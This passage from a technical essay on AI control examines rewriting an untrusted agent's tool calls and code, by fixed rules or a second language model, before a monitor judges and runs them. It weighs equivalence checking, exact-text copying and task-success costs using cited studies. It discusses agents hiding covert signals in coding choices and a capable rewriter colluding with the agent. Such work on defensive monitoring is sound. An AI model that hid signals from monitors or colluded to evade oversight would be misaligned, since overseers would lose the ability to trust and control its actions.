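Refusals should explain the problem. If the application replies that it doesn't support `eval`, the agent can write the command out directly and try again. With only a general error message, the agent may try several other unsupported versions or give up on a task it could have completed.

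### Why the agent should know what ran

An agent that doesn't know about a rewrite may act on false assumptions. Suppose it adds this line to the cache function:

```python
    requests.post('https://stats.example.net/cache', json={"removed": removed})
```

The formatter changes the single quotation marks to double ones before saving the file. If the agent later tries to replace this line and gives its own version as the old string, the edit tool will find no match. The agent could avoid this error if the first edit's result included the line as saved.

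The same applies to shell commands. If the application renames a scratch folder from `run-4821` to `run-1`, the agent needs the new name for its next command. An error message may contain a path that the agent never wrote. The agent also needs a record of the command that ran to answer accurately if a user asks what it did.

There is little evidence on how much this information helps. In Yang, Li and colleagues' study, showing two models how their calls had changed didn't significantly improve their results, but those agents had to find a way around damaged calls. An agent that receives a working canonical command only has to use the right text in its next step.

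Telling the agent about rewrites also shows it which choices the rules erase, and this might help it find the choices that remain. But an agent could learn much of this from the results of its commands anyway. Handley and colleagues assume that an attacker knows how the detector works, possibly from its source code. A rewriter should be designed on the same assumption.

### The cost for different actions

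None of these systems has a published result for the most relevant comparison, in which the same agent does the same tasks with and without a rule-based rewrite of what runs. CARE's effect on task success was close to zero, but CARE ran the emitted calls. Most of the costs in this table are therefore estimates:

| What runs | Likely loss of task success | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A JSON call in canonical form | Small | Estimate. Most tools read the same values from both versions, apart from some very large numbers |
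| A code file after formatting | Small if the project already uses the formatter | Estimate. The agent's later edits have to match the formatted text |
| A simple command rebuilt from its arguments | Moderate | Estimate. Patterns, variables and paths need special treatment |
| A script outside the supported subset | High | Estimate. The application refuses it, so the agent has to find another method |
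| A whole plan in CaMeL's restricted Python | Seven percentage points on AgentDojo | Measured, but the figure includes CaMeL's other defences |

The estimate for simple commands depends heavily on how many of them a task needs. If the rules break a share *p* of commands at random, the chance that a task with *n* commands contains at least one broken command is:

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If each task runs 50 commands, a rewriter that breaks one command in a hundred would affect about 39% of tasks, and one that breaks one in a thousand would affect about 5%. Not all of these tasks would fail, because an agent can often recover when a command reports an error. Silent changes are worse because they produce no error. In the `tar` example, the agent would get a complete archive, and people might not notice the wrong paths until they tried to restore the backup.

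For scripts, the size of the drawback depends on how many the rules support. Jeannerod and colleagues' parser could read nearly all of Debian's installation scripts, but a rewriter must also determine which changes preserve each script's behaviour, so it would probably support far fewer.

Developers could directly measure how much rewriting lowers an agent's success rate by running the agent on a set of harmless tasks, once with the emitted calls and once with the rewritten ones, and approving every call. Any difference beyond chance would come from the rewriting. The test would need to be fairly large. With 300 tasks and a success rate near 57%, as in the tests of CARE, a difference of less than about eight percentage points could easily be chance, although comparing the results task by task would make the test more sensitive.

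Replaying recorded commands in a sandbox would take fewer resources. Developers could run each emitted call and its canonical form from identical starting states, then compare the resulting files and output. This would identify which rule broke a command, but not how well the agent recovers from the failure.

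## Running a version rewritten by a language model

A formatter can standardise the quotation marks in the cache function, but it can't remove the agent's choice to count deleted files with `removed += 1`. The agent could instead have put the old files in a list and taken its length, or moved the deletion into a separate function, and any of these choices can carry a covert signal. It would be very hard to write fixed rules that convert all such versions to the same code, but a second language model can restructure code on request. Researchers studying how to monitor untrusted models have tried having a trusted model edit code before it runs.

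*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) provides some evidence that rewriting weakens signals in the wording of code. It tested watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that let a detector identify the model's output. The watermarks became harder to detect as the researchers changed more of the code, by renaming variables or using a commercial refactoring service. But many of the places where a watermark could go were variable names, which fixed rules can also replace.

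Unlike a canonical form, a model's rewrite also doesn't guarantee that equivalent versions become the same text. If the rewriter turns two equivalent versions into different texts, part of the agent's choice between them remains in the rewrite.

### From emitted code to executed code

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Rewrite.** The second model receives the emitted call and writes a new version, with instructions to preserve its behaviour.
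2. **Check.** The application tests the new version against the original, or asks a model whether the two are equivalent.
3. **Judge.** The monitor reads only the new version.
4. **Run.** The application binds the verdict to the new version and runs that text.
5. **Report.** The agent receives the result together with the text that ran, so its next edit can match the file.

For the cache function, the rewriter might produce this:

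```python
def clean_cache(folder, max_age=30):
    cutoff = time.time() - max_age * 86400
    old_files = [
        entry.path
        for entry in os.scandir(folder)
        if entry.is_file() and entry.stat().st_mtime < cutoff
    ]
    for path in old_files:
        os.remove(path)
    requests.post("https://stats.example.net/cache", json={"removed": len(old_files)})
    return len(old_files)
```

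Normally, both versions delete the same files and send the same number. But the original checks and deletes the files one at a time, while the rewrite checks them all first. If another program removes a file before the check, `entry.stat()` can raise an error. By then the original may have deleted several files, while the rewrite will have deleted none. So the rewrite doesn't strictly preserve behaviour, though it may be the better program.

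As with fixed rules, a bad rewrite mainly threatens the task, because the monitor reads the text that runs.

### How often rewriting changes behaviour

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up Python code from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three standard sets of programming problems. They instructed the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't rewrite it safely. The researchers then used differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on automatically generated inputs, with 1,000 inputs for whole programs and 2,000 for single functions. They counted any difference in output as a change in behaviour.

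Even the best model, GPT-4o, changed the code's behaviour in 18.6% of its rewrites. The worst, Codestral, did so in 35.1%. Across all models, the rate was 22.1% for the short functions in HumanEval and 32.1% for the whole programs in APPS. Rewrites meant to simplify code changed its behaviour about as often as those meant to speed it up.

*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that these rates apply only to 3,538 of the 4,368 rewrites, because Dristi and Dwyer dropped those that didn't compile or took too long. If all the dropped rewrites were faulty, the overall rate would be about 40% instead of 26%.

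*From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026) reports similar results for larger units of code. GPT-4o rewrote each Python class in the ClassEval dataset ten times, and on average 84.4% of the classes passed all their unit tests per run. Retrying helped only a little, since 11% of the classes never passed.

Translation into another programming language would remove even more of the agent's wording, but it fails more often. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), the best model translated 61.0% of Python programs into working Rust. Of its translations, 17.4% didn't compile, 12.8% crashed and 8.7% ran but gave the wrong output. Wrong output is the most worrying failure for an agent, because no error message would reveal the mistake.

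GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. Changing only the wording is also easier than making code faster. Rewriting by fixed rules can also introduce errors. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that conventional refactoring tools can appear to succeed while changing what a Python program does.

### Why passing tests does not establish equivalence

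Of the 933 rewrites that changed behaviour in Dristi and Dwyer's study, 202 (21.7%) passed every test that came with the problem. APPS has about 21 tests per problem and HumanEval about eight, yet the APPS tests missed a slightly larger share of the faulty rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of APPS's extra tests may exercise the same parts of the code.

Fuzzing tries far more inputs, but it can also miss a difference. Because program equivalence is undecidable, no method can settle every case.

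Testing an agent's actions is harder than testing solutions to programming problems. Many actions are one-off commands that have no tests. Tests also tend to check what a function returns, but the main effects of `clean_cache` are the files it deletes and the message it sends. Both versions of the function would pass a test that counted the deleted files in a folder nothing else was changing. To find the difference, a tester would have to think of removing a file while the function was running.

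Comparing a rewrite with the original also requires running the emitted call before the monitor has approved anything. The application would have to run it in a sandbox, where network access and file changes cause the same problems as in any dry run.

### Asking a model whether two programs match

A model could read both versions instead of running them. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The best of 17 models, o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. Accuracy was highest, up to 91.5%, when the equivalent programs differed only in their variable names. It was much lower for programs that run on graphics processors, where o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, so it rejected most of the legitimate rewrites.

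Newer models do much better on short programs. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) made up to five small automated changes to introductory Python programs and tested whether models could tell if the original and changed versions were equivalent. Qwen3-235B was right for 99.7% of the pairs, and five changes were no harder for it than one. But a high score can overstate how well a model understands the code. Mistral-Small-24B scored 94.7% on the same test but correctly identified which change had altered the program's behaviour only 54.4% of the time.

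Longer programs are still difficult, even for recent models. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged 98.8% of single pairs of Java methods. When they chained ten pairs into two longer programs, it was right 72.3% of the time. It still caught nearly all the programs that differed, but recognised only about half of the equivalent ones. Rejecting an equivalent program is the better error, because it only requires another attempt and doesn't let a changed program run.

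False acceptances are more common with code written independently by different people. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa et al., 2026) used solutions from programming competitions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly accepted 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs for the easiest problems and 33.3% for the hardest. It was also more likely to accept a non-equivalent pair when the two programs had a similar structure, as a rewrite and its original usually do.

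In the same study, o4-mini gave inconsistent answers across three identical runs in 18% of 900 cases. Taking the majority answer from several runs would reduce this problem, but some errors persist. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) describes a faulty method rename that a model wrongly judged to preserve behaviour in all five attempts. Using different models helps more, though not always. Sun and colleagues gave 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three models got 24 of them wrong. Some of the reference answers were mistaken, so the true number may be lower.

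A model that checks equivalence has to read the call the agent emitted, so a covert signal in the call can reach it. Even if the signal caused the checker to accept a bad rewrite, the monitor would still read the text that runs. As with two separate monitors, the application should pass on the checker's yes or no but not its explanation.

### Text that must stay exact

Some parts of an action tolerate no rewording at all, as with the old string in an edit call. The table gives other examples:

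| Content | Possible change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The expected hash of a download | One digit goes missing | The check fails, and the agent can't install the file |
| An access key | A letter O becomes a zero | The server refuses the request |
| `requests==2.31.0` | `requests>=2.31.0` | The installer may choose a newer version that behaves differently |
| The regular expression `\d{4}` in Python | `[0-9]{4}` | The pattern no longer matches digits from other scripts, such as Arabic |

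The first two mistakes cause errors that the agent can see. The other two can go unnoticed, and a rewriter might make them on purpose because they look like improvements.

Language models are unreliable at exact copying. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks in which an agent had to pass on items such as signed web addresses and session tokens without changing a byte, often before a deadline. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of runs. Some of the failures were missed deadlines, so the scores don't measure copying alone. Developers can't assume that a newer model copies more accurately. GPT-5.1 scored 48.5%, compared with 70.7% for the older GPT-5, and its additional failures were mostly in preserving exact text.

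Length makes the problem worse. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that small slips add up, so a model that copies short data correctly may almost never copy long data without a mistake. It also suggests that training models to be helpful and concise may encourage them to reorganise data instead of repeating it. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that even GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had difficulty copying 1,000-character strings made of only two letters, in a repeating pattern with random errors. Most keys and hashes are far shorter, but a file edit can easily be longer.

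Developers can avoid most copying errors by keeping exact text away from the rewriter. A program with fixed rules would replace each string and number with a placeholder, let the model restructure the code, and then restore the original text before the monitor reads it. The program could check that no placeholder had disappeared, but it couldn't easily check that each was still in the right place, so a rewriter might swap the source and destination of a copy operation. The rewriter also wouldn't see web addresses or database queries, which often show what the code is for. Any covert signal in the exact text would still reach the monitor.

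### A weaker model rewriting a stronger one's work

Rewriting a model's actions involves the same trade-off that *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes for paraphrasing its reasoning. A paraphraser less capable than the original model may miss important things, but one that is as capable may collude with it.

Developers could use a strong model from another family as the rewriter. But if they trust that model to write the code that runs, they could also have it judge the agent's original calls directly, which would avoid rewriting errors. The argument for a rewriter is therefore strongest when the only trusted model is weaker than the agent, which is also when rewriting is likely to do the most damage.

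Suppose the agent makes a script wait two seconds before it reads a file, because another program may still be writing to that file. A weaker model rewriting the script might remove the wait as unnecessary. The script would then pass its tests on an idle computer but sometimes read only part of the file in real use.

Available comparisons suggest that the strength of the rewriter matters a lot. In *RefactorAssist* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model preserved the code's behaviour significantly more often than the older StarCoder2, although all the models tested often changed it. Weaker models are also worse at checking rewrites. In Fang and colleagues' test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B was right 79.1% of the time on single pairs, nearly 20 percentage points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 10.8% of the time on ten chained pairs.

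A rewrite can also make code harder for the next model to use. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder-30B lost only about three percentage points of accuracy when they worked directly on code deliberately made hard to read. When a model first restored the code to a readable form, accuracy fell more often than it rose, partly because the restored code contained odd constructions. A monitor might have similar trouble with clumsy rewrites, though the study didn't test monitors.

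If a rewrite fails its checks, the application must either ask for another or fail closed, as it must for commands that fixed rules don't support.

### The cost over fifty calls

No one seems to have directly measured how many agent tasks fail when a language model rewrites each action before it runs. The nearest evidence comes from *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of agents on long tasks, which reports that for most models, runs with more tool-call errors were less likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and difficult tasks may cause both the errors and the failures.

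Adding repairs to the earlier calculation for fixed rules gives a rough idea of the cost. This time, let *p* be the probability that a rewritten call keeps its behaviour, *r* the share of failures that the agent repairs, and *n* the number of calls. The probability that every call either keeps its behaviour or gets repaired is:

```
(p + r(1 − p))ⁿ
```

For a task with 50 calls, this gives:

| Chance that a call keeps its behaviour | Share of failures repaired | Runs with no unrepaired failure |
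|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | None | 61% |
| 0.99 | One in ten | 64% |
| 0.99 | Half | 78% |
| 0.999 | None | 95% |

At GPT-4o's rate in Dristi and Dwyer's study, almost no run would get through 50 rewrites without a failure. However, many of an agent's calls are much simpler than the code in that study. Developers could also use fixed rules for the simple calls and the model only for code. If only 10 of the 50 calls went to a rewriter with *p* = 0.99, about 90% of runs would have no failure.

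The calculation assumes that a failure in one call doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. Real failures may cluster. For example, a rewriter that always mishandles Makefiles would spoil most tasks that involve one and few that don't. More than 61% of runs could then be free of errors at the same average failure rate.

Interactions between calls can have the opposite effect. A rewriter might rename a function in one file and keep the old name in another. Each file would look fine alone, but the program would crash. Fang and colleagues observed something similar when models repaired bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every task that contained one bug, so it should have solved every task with three if the repairs were independent, but it solved only 78.6% of them. The researchers deliberately combined bugs from shared files, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work. An early failure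 can also cause later ones if the agent continues from a damaged file.

The table may overstate the number of failed tasks, because not every change in behaviour ruins a task. But the assumption that agents repair half of the failures looks optimistic. *SecondChance* (2026) restarted agents from points where an error had already occurred. Telling them that there was an error or where it was barely affected how often they corrected it. Given a repair plan, the best of 12 models completed 54% of the recoveries on tasks with a known fix, and six models completed fewer than 10%. Some runs finished the user's task but left the damage in place, so a developer who measured only task success would miss part of the harm.
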